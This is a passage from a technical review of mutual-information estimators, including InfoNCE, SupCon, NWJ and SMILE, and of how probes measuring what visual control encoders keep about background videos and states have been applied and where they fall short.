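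The simplest solution is to list each of the 20 labels once, which turns the probe back into an ordinary classifier with the constant ln 20. Many researchers who train encoders on labelled data instead use a supervised contrastive loss called SupCon (Khosla et al., 2020), and some have read it as a bound on mutual information. SupCon compares representations with one another. For each image in a batch, the positives are the other images with the same label. The loss is the average, over these positives, of minus the log of the positive's share in the total score of all the other images. With P positives, the shares add up to at most one, so the loss is at least ln P.

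Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, examined whether SupCon gives a bound in the way InfoNCE does. They derived a general formula for losses that represent a class in one way when it is the match and in another way when it is a negative:

I(Z; E) ≥ 1 + ln K − L − R

K is the batch size, and R is the ratio of the summed scores under the two ways of representing a class, averaged over images and labels drawn independently of each other. If the two ways are the same, R equals 1 and the formula reduces to ln K − L. SupCon uses the mean of the class's representations for the match and individual images for the negatives, so R need not equal 1. Jeong and Hero conclude that SupCon alone may not be a strict lower bound, and that reducing it doesn't necessarily increase the mutual information.

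A small calculation confirms that the bound is not strict. With ten equally likely labels and a batch of 256, an image has 25.5 positives on average, and the lowest possible loss is about 3.22 nats. The bound is then ln 256 − 3.22 = 2.32 nats, slightly more than the labels' entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. A valid lower bound could not exceed the entropy.

Jeong and Hero propose a corrected loss, ProjNCE, that adds R to the contrastive term. Training with ProjNCE instead of SupCon changes accuracy only modestly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 93.90 per cent with ProjNCE and 93.47 per cent with SupCon. On another set, Caltech256, SupCon was more accurate, at 83.18 per cent compared with 81.08 per cent for ProjNCE. Jeong and Hero also approximate R from the batch, so a figure in nats computed this way would still not be a guaranteed bound.

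Choi and Kwak present the uncorrected formula, ln K − L, as a valid lower bound for SupCon. They first move the average over the positives inside the logarithm, which is a valid inequality. They then treat the average score among the positives as an estimate of the density p(z | e), and the average score over the whole batch as an estimate of p(z). The last step, which they mark with an approximation sign, replaces both estimates with the true densities. Estimates from a finite batch can err in either direction, so this approximate derivation does not prove that the formula never overstates the information.

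Using the wrong constant can cause errors much larger than 0.02 nats. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REFACTOR-VLA*, describe a system that learns reusable skills from robot demonstrations. They add a SupCon loss on the task label when training its world model, the network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. To explain why this helps, they apply ln K − L with a batch of about 256 and final losses between 0.4 and 1.2, and observe that the bound stays well above zero. They do not calculate its value, which would be between 4.35 and 5.15 nats. But each set of demonstrations has only ten task labels (nine in one test set), so the mutual information can be at most 2.30 nats, about half the supposed lower bound.

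The reported losses are also far below 3.22 nats, the minimum for the standard SupCon loss with ten balanced labels and a batch of that size. Shaik and Venkataraman do not specify how they treated fragments with the same label. Either leaving the other same-label fragments out of the sum or computing the loss separately on smaller parts of the batch would explain such low values. In both cases, ln 256 is the wrong constant. Their main finding, that adding the loss raises the agreement between the system's clusters and the true tasks, does not depend on this constant. Agreement rose in all four sets of demonstrations, from an average of 0.49 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

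### Binning the state, or predicting it directly

A researcher can avoid InfoNCE by dividing the range of the angle into bins and training an ordinary classifier to predict the bin. The bin is a function of the state, so I(Z; S) is at least as large as the information about the bin, and the bound for labels applies without change. With 20 equally likely bins, the bound can be at most ln 20 = 3.00 nats. This method is simple and works well for a single angle. Four variables with 20 bins each have 160,000 combinations, most of which would have few or no training images. A researcher can bin each variable separately, but the four bounds do not in general add up to a bound for the whole state, because the variables may share information.

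Another option is a network that predicts the state directly, in the form of a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a standard deviation that depend on z. Its loss is the average of minus the log of the density q(s | z) that it assigns to the true state, and the KL argument gives

I(Z; S) ≥ h(S) − L

This bound is not capped at ln K. Suppose the angle is evenly spread over half a radian, and the network predicts it with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 radians and correctly outputs that error as its standard deviation. The angle's entropy is −0.693 nats and the loss is −3.186 nats, so the bound is −0.693 + 3.186 = 2.493 nats. Measuring the angle in degrees would raise both the entropy and the loss by 4.05 nats and leave the bound unchanged.

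Computing the bound requires knowing h(S). In a simulator, the experimenter can sometimes draw the state at random from a known distribution, so h(S) can be calculated. The distribution of states that an agent visits is not known in this way. Treating these states as Gaussian risks overstating h(S), and with it the bound, because a Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with the same variance. For the evenly spread angle, both would be 0.18 nats too high. As with labels, comparing two encoders on the same states requires only their losses, because h(S) cancels. For an absolute figure when h(S) is unknown, InfoNCE is safer, provided that the negatives are independent draws and the information is well below ln K.

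## How far can the estimate fall below the true value?

For a label, the estimate H(E) − L falls below I(Z; E) by exactly the KL gap, L − H(E | Z). The gap can be wide because the probe is of a kind that cannot express the true probabilities, because it has seen too few images, or because the researchers stopped training too soon. To separate these causes, let L_best be the lowest expected loss that any setting of the probe's weights could reach, and let L_fit be the expected loss of the setting that fits the training images best. Then

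L − H(E | Z) = [L_best − H(E | Z)] + [L_fit − L_best] + [L − L_fit]

From left to right, the brackets are the family gap, the sample gap and the training gap.

The family gap can be as large as the information itself. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One video plays when the signs agree and another when they differ. The representation determines the video, so it holds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information about it. But the best a linear probe can do is give each video a probability of one half, so its estimate is zero however many images it trains on. A probe with one hidden layer can bring the loss close to zero.

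As a rule of thumb, a probe with d free weights that can express the true probabilities has a sample gap of about d/(2N) nats when it trains on N independent images. A linear probe from a representation of 50 numbers to 20 labels has 969 free weights, so with 10,000 images the gap is about 0.05 nats. One can also check the gap by comparing held-out and training loss. Their difference is on average at least as large as the sample gap, because the training loss of the best-fitting weights is on average below L_best and L_fit is above L_best.

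Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so a linear probe trained to convergence has no training gap. A probe with several layers can get stuck above the minimum loss, which is another reason to train several probes. The training gap can be negative, because stopping early sometimes prevents overfitting.

InfoNCE has the same three gaps, with the position of the match as the label, and one more term from the proof of the bound:

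I(Z; S) − (ln K − L) = family gap + sample gap + training gap + I(C; Z)

The last term comes from the objective, so even a perfect probe would not remove it. It is positive for every finite K unless the representation holds no information about the state. The family gap can also be large here. *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) points out that InfoNCE in practice uses a highly restricted class of scoring functions, so we should expect a loose bound.

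### A limit on every method

A better estimator cannot remove the shortfall in general. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any rule that estimates mutual information from N independent samples and whose estimate, whatever the distribution, is at or below the true value with probability at least 0.99. They proved that when N is at least 50, the estimate is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This limit is 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples and 32.6 nats for a million.

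The argument resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose a researcher has recorded 10,000 states from a simulator, and no two are alike. The states may come from a continuous range, but they would look the same if the simulator had drawn them from a fixed list of ten billion, because 10,000 draws from such a list have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat. With such a list, the entropy of the state would be at most ln 10¹⁰ = 23.03 nats, and no representation could hold more information than that about the state. A rule that often reported more than 23.03 nats for the continuous range would do so almost as often for the list, and its reports for the list would be wrong.

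The limit hardly matters for the environment label. The researcher knows that there are 20 videos, so the information cannot exceed 2.996 nats, and even 50 samples would allow 12.8. The entropy H(E) is also known by design, which leaves only the loss to estimate, and McAllester and Stratos show that this part is easy. If no single image can have a loss above F, the average over N independent held-out images is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

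F × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the expected loss. To keep F small, one can mix a 1 per cent share of a uniform guess into the probe's probabilities. Every label then gets at least 0.0005, so F is 7.6 nats, and the change adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss. With 10,000 held-out images and 95 per cent confidence, the measured loss is within about 0.10 nats of L. The bound for the label is therefore a statement that ordinary amounts of data can support.

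The limit can matter greatly for a continuous state. A body with nine joints has 18 positions and velocities. If they are independent and evenly spread, and a representation gives each to within a hundredth of its range, it holds 82.9 nats about the state. Certifying that amount without assumptions about the distribution would take at least 8 × 10¹⁶ independent samples. The limit is less severe for the cart and pole. The theorem would allow a rule to certify the 11.98 nats of the earlier example from 10,000 samples, but InfoNCE could not, because its ceiling at K = 10,000 is 9.2 nats.

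### Bias and variance

Some bounds have no ceiling at ln K, but they pay for it with unstable estimates. The best known is the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. If g(s, z) is the probe's guess at the density ratio, the bound is

I(Z; S) ≥ average of ln g over matching pairs − average of g over non-matching pairs + 1

With the correct ratio, the average over non-matching pairs is exactly 1 and the bound equals the mutual information. The average over a finite sample can be far from 1. Suppose the representation narrows the state to one part in 22,026, so that it holds 10 nats. For a non-matching pair, the ratio is then 22,026 with probability 1/22,026 and zero otherwise. In a batch of 64 such pairs, the ratios are usually all zero, and the estimate is 10 − 0 + 1 = 11 nats. About one batch in 344 contains a pair with a nonzero ratio, and the estimate is then about −333 nats.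 The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, but the estimate from any single batch is unreliable.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with the correct ratio, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true value in nats and n is the number of non-matching pairs. Each additional nat therefore requires nearly three times as many non-matching pairs for the same stability. InfoNCE avoids this problem because its denominator includes the matching pair's score, so the estimate can't exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidates.

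In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of bound on data whose mutual information was known. They drew pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors and changed the mutual information over time by changing the correlation between them. In a harder version, they multiplied one vector by a random matrix and cubed each entry, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. With batches of 64, the InfoNCE estimates were stable but levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size, while the NWJ estimates could go higher but varied widely. Even when the probe was given the correct density ratio, which removes any error due to its family or training, InfoNCE's error grew in proportion to the true value once the estimate had reached its ceiling. They also constructed a family of bounds between the two, which did best on the cubed data,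 but none of their methods had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small.

Song and Ermon repeated the comparison with the same batch size and published the figures. They also tested their own estimator, SMILE, which limits how high or low the estimated ratio can go when averaging over non-matching pairs. The table gives the results on the plain Gaussian data, using the tightest limit for SMILE.

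| True value (nats) | InfoNCE bias | InfoNCE variance | NWJ bias | NWJ variance | SMILE bias | SMILE variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 16.50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 5.89 | 0.00 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

When the true value was 10 nats, InfoNCE gave about 4.1, just under ln 64 = 4.16, with almost no variation from batch to batch, so a stable estimate is not necessarily accurate. (The last NWJ variance may be unreliable, because Song and Ermon give a mean squared error of only 28.4 for the same case, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance.) SMILE looks much better, but its limit on the ratio can make the average over non-matching pairs too small, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower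 bound. On the cubed data, its bias at 10 nats was 2.16, even though the true value was the same as for the original data.

These benchmarks are also easier than a real probing experiment. Poole and colleagues note that the benchmarks assume unlimited data and no overfitting, so they lack the sample gap that arises when a probe trains on a fixed set of stored representations.

Another way around the ceiling is to estimate two entropies and subtract. McAllester and Stratos fit one model to the states alone and another to the states given the representation, and take the difference between the two losses. It is the direct prediction method for continuous states, with a fitted model in place of the unknown h(S). Since the loss of the first model is at least h(S), the difference can come out too high as well as too low. In a test on 128-dimensional Gaussians, with 128 samples at each training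 step, it was very accurate:

| True value (nats) | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

MINE is another neural estimator without a ceiling at ln K. McAllester and Stratos tuned each method to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known answer, so the figures show every method at its best. The entropy method also had the advantage of modeling Gaussian data with a Gaussian distribution, although a second version that used the wrong type of distribution did about as well.

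### Checks when nobody knows the true value

No one knows the true mutual information between a real image and a representation, so Song and Ermon proposed testing whether estimates at least behave like mutual information, using photographs and handwritten digits. In the first test, they estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows. The estimate should be zero with no rows and should never fall as rows are added. In the second, they used two copies of the image, with the top rows of one and three fewer rows of the other. The shorter strip adds no information, so the estimate should be the same as in the first test. In the third, they used two unrelated images and the top rows of each, and the estimate should double.

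InfoNCE passed the tests with one image and with two copies. For two unrelated images, the estimates from InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE failed to double except when Y had very few rows. With many rows, the ratio approached 1 instead of 2. In a variant where Y was a randomly enlarged, rotated or shifted version of a digit, InfoNCE's ratio was 1.00 in all three cases, as one would expect if both estimates had reached the ceiling. The estimates from a method based on generative models doubled almost perfectly in the test with rows, but the method did poorly when there was little information to find. Song and Ermon concluded that no estimator passed every test.

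The doubling test suits visual control. A researcher can pair up unrelated images, join their representations and their states, and check whether the estimate doubles. If it barely changes, the estimate was already close to its ceiling and can't be used to rank encoders. Researchers still use tests of this kind. *MIST* (2025), for example, applies all three to an estimator that learns from examples with known answers.

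### An anchor for the scores

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, but argue that it should not count as a valid estimator because it measures a different quantity. That quantity, a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, stays below the mutual information for every finite K, even when ln K is larger than the true value.

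They also quantify this difference, but the limits they give are too low. For a true value of 2 bits (1.39 nats), they calculate that InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. A representation that narrows the pole's angle to a quarter of its range holds exactly 2 bits, and with a perfect scoring function its InfoNCE estimate is 1.32 bits with four candidates and 1.97 bits with 64. Their broader conclusion still holds because it follows from the term I(C; Z), but at K = 64 the estimate in this example is less than 2 per cent below the true value.

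Their remedy starts from the factor c(z) in the best InfoNCE score. If the scores were equal to the density ratio, one could estimate the mutual information as the average of ln f(s, z) over matching pairs, with no ceiling. But InfoNCE leaves c(z) undetermined. Ryu and colleagues add some lists that contain no match, and an extra answer, the anchor, for "none of these". The probe's probabilities become

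probability that candidate i is the match = f(sᵢ, z) / [ν + Σ f(sⱼ, z)]

probability that there is no match = ν / [ν + Σ f(sⱼ, z)]

where ν is a constant that sets how common the lists without a match are. Ryu and colleagues use ν = 1, which makes them as common as lists with the match in any one given position. Since ν is fixed, doubling all the scores now changes the probabilities. For the representation that reveals a tenth of the angle's range, the correct score is 10 for a candidate in the right tenth and 0 elsewhere. If a list has one candidate in the right tenth, the probability of "none" is 1/11. With doubled scores it would be 1/21, and the loss would be higher. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the density ratio itself, and the average of ln f over matching pairs is ln 10 = 2.30 nats even with K = 10, where InfoNCE gives 1.77.

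Ryu and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark by Lee and Rhee (2024) that includes Gaussian data, images of digits, and language-model representations of film reviews. The benchmark sets the true value by pairing items of the same class and adding a controlled amount of noise. The true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, and the batch size was 64, so plain InfoNCE could not have produced an estimate above 6 bits. Over 20 runs, the anchored version followed the true values most closely on all three kinds of data. A version with a single candidate did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on images and text, so a large K still helps the probe learn the ratio.

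The learned ratios were also useful for predicting whether two proteins interact. The anchored scores ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one 80 per cent of the time for one class of proteins and 97 per cent for another, compared with 77 and 95 per cent for the next best method. But the anchor made little difference when training encoders. A linear probe classified CIFAR-100 photographs correctly 65.98 per cent of the time when the encoder was trained with InfoNCE and 65.74 per cent when it was trained with the anchor.

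In a probing experiment, adding the anchor means the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. If the scores for matching pairs are twice the true ratio, the estimate is ln 2 = 0.69 nats too high, and the error can't be detected from the result. The theorem of McAllester and Stratos also applies to the anchored estimate, so good benchmark results don't guarantee that it will be accurate in general. When the information is well below ln K, plain InfoNCE underestimates it only slightly and remains a lower bound. When the information is near or above ln K, the anchored estimate is more informative, and it makes sense to report both.

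### When the true value is infinite

All of these comparisons assume a finite true value, but the true value is often infinite when the state is continuous and the encoder is deterministic, as encoders usually are. McAllester and Stratos show that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the highest value one can approach by dividing both into ever finer bins. Suppose one of the numbers in Z equals the pole's angle, and we divide both ranges into the same n equally likely bins. The bin of that number then determines the bin of the angle, so the information between the bins is ln n, which grows without limit as n increases.

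An encoder can hold infinite information about the angle without copying it exactly. For example, it could output the angle divided by a million, next to much larger numbers about the traffic. A probe would read the angle far more easily from an encoder that copies it exactly, so its loss would be lower there. But I(Z; S) is infinite for both encoders, so the difference in loss would lie entirely in the gaps.

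On a computer the true value is finite, but it could still be far above the estimate. A 32-bit number can hold up to 32 × ln 2 = 22.2 nats, so a representation of 50 such numbers could hold over 1,000. The exact value would depend on the number format and on how finely the simulator draws the pole. An estimate of 4.05 nats with K = 256 is a correct lower bound, but it depends on K, the design of the probe and the number of images as well as on the encoder, and can't be interpreted without them. With K = 4,096, the estimate might be 6 nats for the same encoder.

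Researchers can get a finite quantity by adding noise to the representation before probing. If Z contains the angle, evenly spread over half a radian, and the added Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noisy number holds about 4.80 nats. If the encoder had output a tenth of the angle, the same noise would leave only 2.49 nats. The noise determines how small a difference counts as information, so researchers have to put representations on a common scale before comparing them.

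The environment label has a milder version of the problem, since I(Z; E) is always finite. If no two videos share a frame and the encoder gives different vectors for different images, I(Z; E) is exactly ln 20, even if the encoder's weights are random. Two encoders that meet this condition can still have very different environment losses, and the whole difference comes from how easily the probe can tell the videos apart.

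## How has the method been used to compare visual control agents?

Yang and colleagues tested their training method with two probes, one that predicts the environment label and another that predicts the true state. The method is based on the block model, in which changes between images include the background's own dynamics, qᵉ(x′ | x). Training an encoder to predict the next image therefore encourages it to keep information about the background, whereas rewards depend only on the state and the actions. If this reasoning is right, an encoder trained to predict rewards should have a high environment loss and a low state loss, and adding a task that predicts image dynamics should lower the environment loss.

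### The encoders

The method, Characteristic Reward Sequence Prediction (CRESP), trains the encoder to predict the distribution of the next five rewards, given an observation and the next five actions. A probability density over five rewards is hard to learn directly, so CRESP predicts the distribution's characteristic function, which determines the distribution completely. This function gives the averages of cos⟨ω, R⟩ and sin⟨ω, R⟩, where R is the reward sequence and ⟨ω, R⟩ is a discounted sum of its rewards with weights ω.

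The average of sin(ωR) can distinguish reward distributions that have the same mean. Suppose a single reward R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0.5, the same as for a reward that is always 0.5. But with ω = π and no discounting, the average of sin(ωR) is 0 for the uncertain reward and 1 for the certain one. During training, CRESP draws 256 random weight vectors ω and compares its predictions with the cosines and sines of the rewards that the agent received.

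Yang and colleagues probed four other encoders for comparison:

- RP predicts the expected values of the next rewards instead of their distribution.
- RDP adds a contrastive task to RP, in which the representation of one observation must pick out the representation of the next. The background in one frame is a good clue to the background in the next, so the task encourages the encoder to keep it.
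- RDP-DBC also uses a bisimulation metric, a distance between observations that is small when they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. It trains the distances between representations to match this metric.
- DrQ has no prediction task. It trains the agent on randomly shifted copies of its images, and it was among the best methods on the standard versions of these control tasks.

Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for representations that determine the distribution of the next T rewards. The best agent that uses such a representation falls short of the best possible return by at most 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is a limit on the size of a reward and γ is the discount factor. With their settings, T = 5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 190 r̄. Any two discounted returns differ by at most 200 r̄, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at T = 5, and finding out what the encoder has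 kept requires an experiment.

### The measurement

Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 environment steps with two background videos. They then collected 100,000 transitions from 800 episodes in 20 environments whose backgrounds the agents had never seen. The new backgrounds make the test harder, because an encoder might learn to ignore the two training videos but not others.

One probe predicted the environment label, a number from 1 to 20, and the other matched representations to the simulator's states. Each had three layers. Yang and colleagues trained the probes on 80,000 of the transitions, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and evaluated them on the other 20,000 every ten epochs (passes through the training data). They reported the final cross-entropy for three random seeds.

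CRESP had the highest environment loss and the lowest state loss. RP also had a low state loss, while RDP and RDP-DBC had higher ones. RP and RDP had almost identical environment losses. Yang and colleagues show the losses in a figure and describe only their order in the text, so these results are best read as a ranking.

The ranking supports CRESP, but only part of the reasoning behind it. If predicting image dynamics brings the background into the representation, RDP should have had a clearly lower environment loss than RP. Instead, its state loss was higher. The encoder has only 50 outputs, but the background is unlikely to have displaced information about the state, because the environment loss should then have fallen as well.

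The reason for CRESP's advantage over RP is also unclear. The physics simulator is deterministic, so a state and a sequence of actions lead to only one sequence of rewards, and the expected rewards determine the whole distribution. CRESP's advantage therefore can't come from information that the expected rewards lack. It may come from a richer training signal, since CRESP has 512 targets for each observation (a cosine and a sine for each of 256 weight vectors), while RP has one for each reward.

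### A repeat with more encoders

Much the same group of researchers later repeated the measurement in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They kept the probe design and the numbers of transitions, episodes and environments, but changed the set of encoders. They added CRESP-T, which predicts the characteristic function with a transformer, a network that is good at relating items in a sequence. CRESP-T also has a loss term for the phase of the characteristic function, because two small complex numbers can be close together and still have opposite phases.

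TDP, the more informative addition, predicts image dynamics but not rewards. It uses a contrastive task to match the representation of an observation to that of one several steps later. Wang and colleagues compared TDP with an encoder that predicts the reward sequence directly, which they call RSP, and with a version of RDP that combines the two tasks.

CRESP and CRESP-T again had the highest environment losses and the lowest state losses. RSP, TDP and RDP had nearly equal environment losses, and RSP had the lowest state loss of the three. Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting expected rewards is not a good way to discard the background. The result further weakens the original explanation, because even an encoder whose only prediction task was image dynamics did not have a noticeably lower environment loss than one that predicted rewards.

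The training procedure may explain this. In all these agents, the encoder also learns from the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future return. Even TDP's encoder therefore learns partly from rewards, and the comparison includes no encoder trained on images alone.

Three seeds are also few for a ranking. If two encoders were equally good, all three runs of one would still beat all three runs of the other about one time in ten. CRESP came first on both measures in both papers, which is stronger evidence than either result alone, although the papers share most of their methods and several researchers.

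### Returns on unseen backgrounds

Yang and colleagues also tested the agents with 30 unseen background videos. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over six trials for the three best methods. The highest possible return is 1,000. CURL trains its encoder on a contrastive task, matching two crops of the same image.

| Task | CRESP | DrQ | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 665 ± 185 | 570 ± 126 | 167 ± 142 |
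| Cartpole, swing-up | 689 ± 49 | 506 ± 54 | 329 ± 45 |
| Cheetah, run | 327 ± 54 | 295 ± 24 | 185 ± 39 |
| Finger, spin | 778 ± 154 | 654 ± 157 | 745 ± 78 |
| Reacher, easy | 667 ± 82 | 683 ± 177 | 714 ± 81 |
| Walker, walk | 794 ± 83 | 661 ± 126 | 746 ± 41 |

CRESP had the highest mean in five of the six tasks. Its lead was clearest in the cartpole task, where the agent has to swing the pole up before balancing it. In several other tasks, the difference was small compared with the variation between trials.

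On the cartpole, RP came closer to CRESP than DrQ did. In a separate comparison with three seeds, RP's return was 575 when it predicted five rewards ahead, compared with 687 for CRESP. RP did worst at that length, however, and averaged over lengths of one, three, five and seven, its return was 625, compared with 658 for CRESP.

CRESP's advantage over DrQ also depends on the number of training videos. Wang and colleagues report average returns across all six tasks of 649 for CRESP and 566 for DrQ with two training videos, and 674 and 635 with three. With only one, DrQ was ahead, 499 to 439. They applied the probes only to agents trained with two videos, so the probes do not show whether CRESP still filters out new backgrounds after training with one.

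### When one episode is on both sides of the split

Both papers describe sampling 80,000 transitions for training and using the rest for evaluation. Neither says that the researchers kept each episode within one set. If they sampled transitions at random, nearly every episode has frames in both sets. An episode has 125 transitions on average, of which about 100 would go into training and 25 into evaluation. In the middle of an episode, 96 per cent of the evaluation frames would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and 64 per cent would have both.

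Neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated cheetah that stays in one posture for several steps because its untrained policy has got it stuck. The paper raises this as a problem for contrastive training, which treats such frames as negatives. In a probing experiment, the risk is that the probe recognises these near-identical frames.

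Suppose an encoder outputs only the exact position, angle and velocities of the cart and pole, and these states have the same distribution in all 20 environments, so that I(Z; E) is zero. During an episode, the representation follows a smooth path. The probe is trained on most of the points on this path, all with the same label, for example environment 7. An evaluation frame from this episode lies on the path between two training frames, so the probe can assign it to environment 7 by having memorised the path, without any information about the video.

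The probe may well be large enough to do this. If its hidden layers have 1,024 units, like those of the other networks in the paper, it has about 1.1 million weights for 80,000 training frames. Suppose it recognises the episode for half of the evaluation frames and predicts their labels correctly with near certainty, but gives all 20 labels equal probability for the other half. Its loss is then about 1.50 nats. Subtracting this from ln 20 gives an estimate of 1.50 nats of information about the environment, even though the representation holds none.

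A similar leak can affect the state loss. Within an episode, the video advances as the pole moves, so each stretch of background goes with a particular stretch of the pole's path. A probe that recognises the background could recall the states that went with it in training. An encoder could then get a lower state loss by keeping the background, even if its representation would be useless for finding the pole's angle in a new episode. (The same video plays in many episodes, about 40 if the researchers divided them evenly, which makes this harder.)

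Leaks like these are unlikely to explain CRESP's low state loss, because background information should help most when an encoder keeps more of it, and CRESP apparently kept the least. Their effect on the ranking by environment loss is harder to predict. CRESP's precise information about the state would help a probe recognise episodes, lowering CRESP's environment loss and making the encoder look worse than it is. But another encoder that keeps some of the state and some of the background might make episodes even easier to recognise, which would exaggerate CRESP's lead.

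Splitting the data by episode prevents this leakage. For example, 640 episodes can be used for training and 160 for evaluation, with eight evaluation episodes from each of the 20 environments. Researchers can check an existing split for leakage by giving all the frames in each episode the same random label from 1 to 20 and retraining the probe. If whole episodes are held out, the expected loss is at least ln 20, or about 2.996 nats, because the frames of a new episode contain no information about its random label. If the loss on the original split is well below this value, the probe is recognising episodes.

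Holding out whole episodes also shows more accurately how much independent data there is. With 10,000 independent images, the guaranteed margin of error calculated earlier was about 0.10 nats. If each of 160 episodes counts as one independent observation, the same formula gives 0.82 nats. The formula assumes the worst case, so the real margin is probably smaller, but differences of a few hundredths of a nat between encoders would mean little.

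### Other choices that affect the numbers

Neither paper gives a formula for the cross-entropy between representations and continuous states. Both describe their approach as based on contrastive learning, which suggests InfoNCE, but neither specifies the number of candidates, K, or how the negatives were drawn. Without K, readers cannot convert the state loss into nats of information. The ranking is still meaningful if K and the negatives were the same for every encoder and the estimates stayed well below the ceiling of ln K.

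Even the scale of the environment loss is uncertain. Both papers use the same phrase about contrastive learning for that probe, but they represent the label as a list of 20 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, which suggests an ordinary classifier. With an ordinary classifier, a loss of 2.9 nats would give a lower bound of only 0.10 nats. If the probe had to pick the right label from 256 candidates with repetitions, the same loss would give a bound of 2.65 nats, or 88 per cent of the label's entropy. Yang and colleagues put their code online, and anyone who wants absolute figures would have to settle these details first.

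The two papers also differ in which loss they report. Yang and colleagues report the final value. A probe trained for too long can overfit, which raises its loss on the evaluation data, so a high final environment loss could partly reflect overfitting. Wang and colleagues evaluate every ten epochs and report the best value, presumably the lowest. This avoids the problem but makes the reported loss slightly too low, because the same data is used to choose the epoch and to report the result. Choosing the epoch on a third set of episodes would remove this bias. Since CRESP did best under both rules, overfitting late in training is unlikely to explain its high environment loss.

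Neither paper reports which policy collected the 800 episodes, and this could matter more. An untrained policy leaves the pole hanging down most of the time, whereas a good one keeps it upright. Each agent also trained on images from its own attempts, so its encoder learned most about the states it visited. If a CRESP agent collected the episodes, they would contain the states that CRESP encoders had trained on most often, and the state loss would favour CRESP. A fairer test would use equal numbers of episodes from several agents.

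### Encoders trained on the same images

In *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022) avoided this last difficulty by training all their encoders, which had different objectives, on the same fixed collection of recordings. The recordings show a simulated two-legged walker standing, walking forwards and walking backwards in front of videos from the public collection that Yang and colleagues used. Expert policies with access to the true state controlled the walker.

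Yamada and colleagues call an encoder task-induced if it learns from information about earlier tasks, such as rewards or demonstrations. They probed the task-induced encoders TARP-BC, which learns to imitate recorded actions, and TARP-V, which learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards. They compared these with encoders trained without task information. The unsupervised encoders included a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image, and ATC, which uses a contrastive task to match images from nearby moments.

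One set of probes identified which background video was playing, and another predicted the positions of the walker's joints. With the unsupervised encoders, the probes identified the video perfectly. With the task-induced encoders, they identified the video less accurately and predicted the joint positions with smaller errors. The perfect score is the only number given in the text, and the other results appear in a chart.

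Fano's inequality implies that a perfect score leaves no uncertainty about the label, so the unsupervised representations contain the label's full entropy. This holds only if the score would also be perfect on new episodes, and Yamada and colleagues do not describe how they split the frames. A perfect score also cannot show which unsupervised encoder makes the background easiest to read, because the cross-entropy could still differ between encoders.

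The errors on the joints give only the differences between encoders in the lower bound on information, not its absolute value, without the differential entropy of the joint positions. If a probe predicts a joint angle with a Gaussian distribution of the correct width, halving the typical error raises this bound by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The probes could also predict the joints from the unsupervised representations, though less accurately, so these encoders had kept some information about both the walker and the video.

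As with CRESP, the encoders with the least readable background also had the most readable state. But the two sets of results seem to disagree about reward prediction. TARP-V, which predicts a sum of rewards, filtered out much of the background, but RSP, which predicts a sequence of them, had about the same environment loss as TDP. This may be because TARP-V was compared with an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the background, whereas RSP was compared with TDP, which belongs to an agent that also learns from rewards.

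Yamada and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained agents to make the walker run. Agents learned faster with the task-induced encoders than with the unsupervised ones. Across the four test environments, which included a driving simulator, learning was up to twice as efficient. TARP-V sometimes did worse than TARP-BC. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an encoder can predict some rewards without representing everything relevant to the task.

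They also used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the representation. The important pixels were mostly on the walker for the task-induced encoder, but scattered over the scene for the unsupervised ones. Such maps are easy to understand, but they don't measure how much information the representation contains, since a few background pixels with a weak influence could be enough to identify the video.

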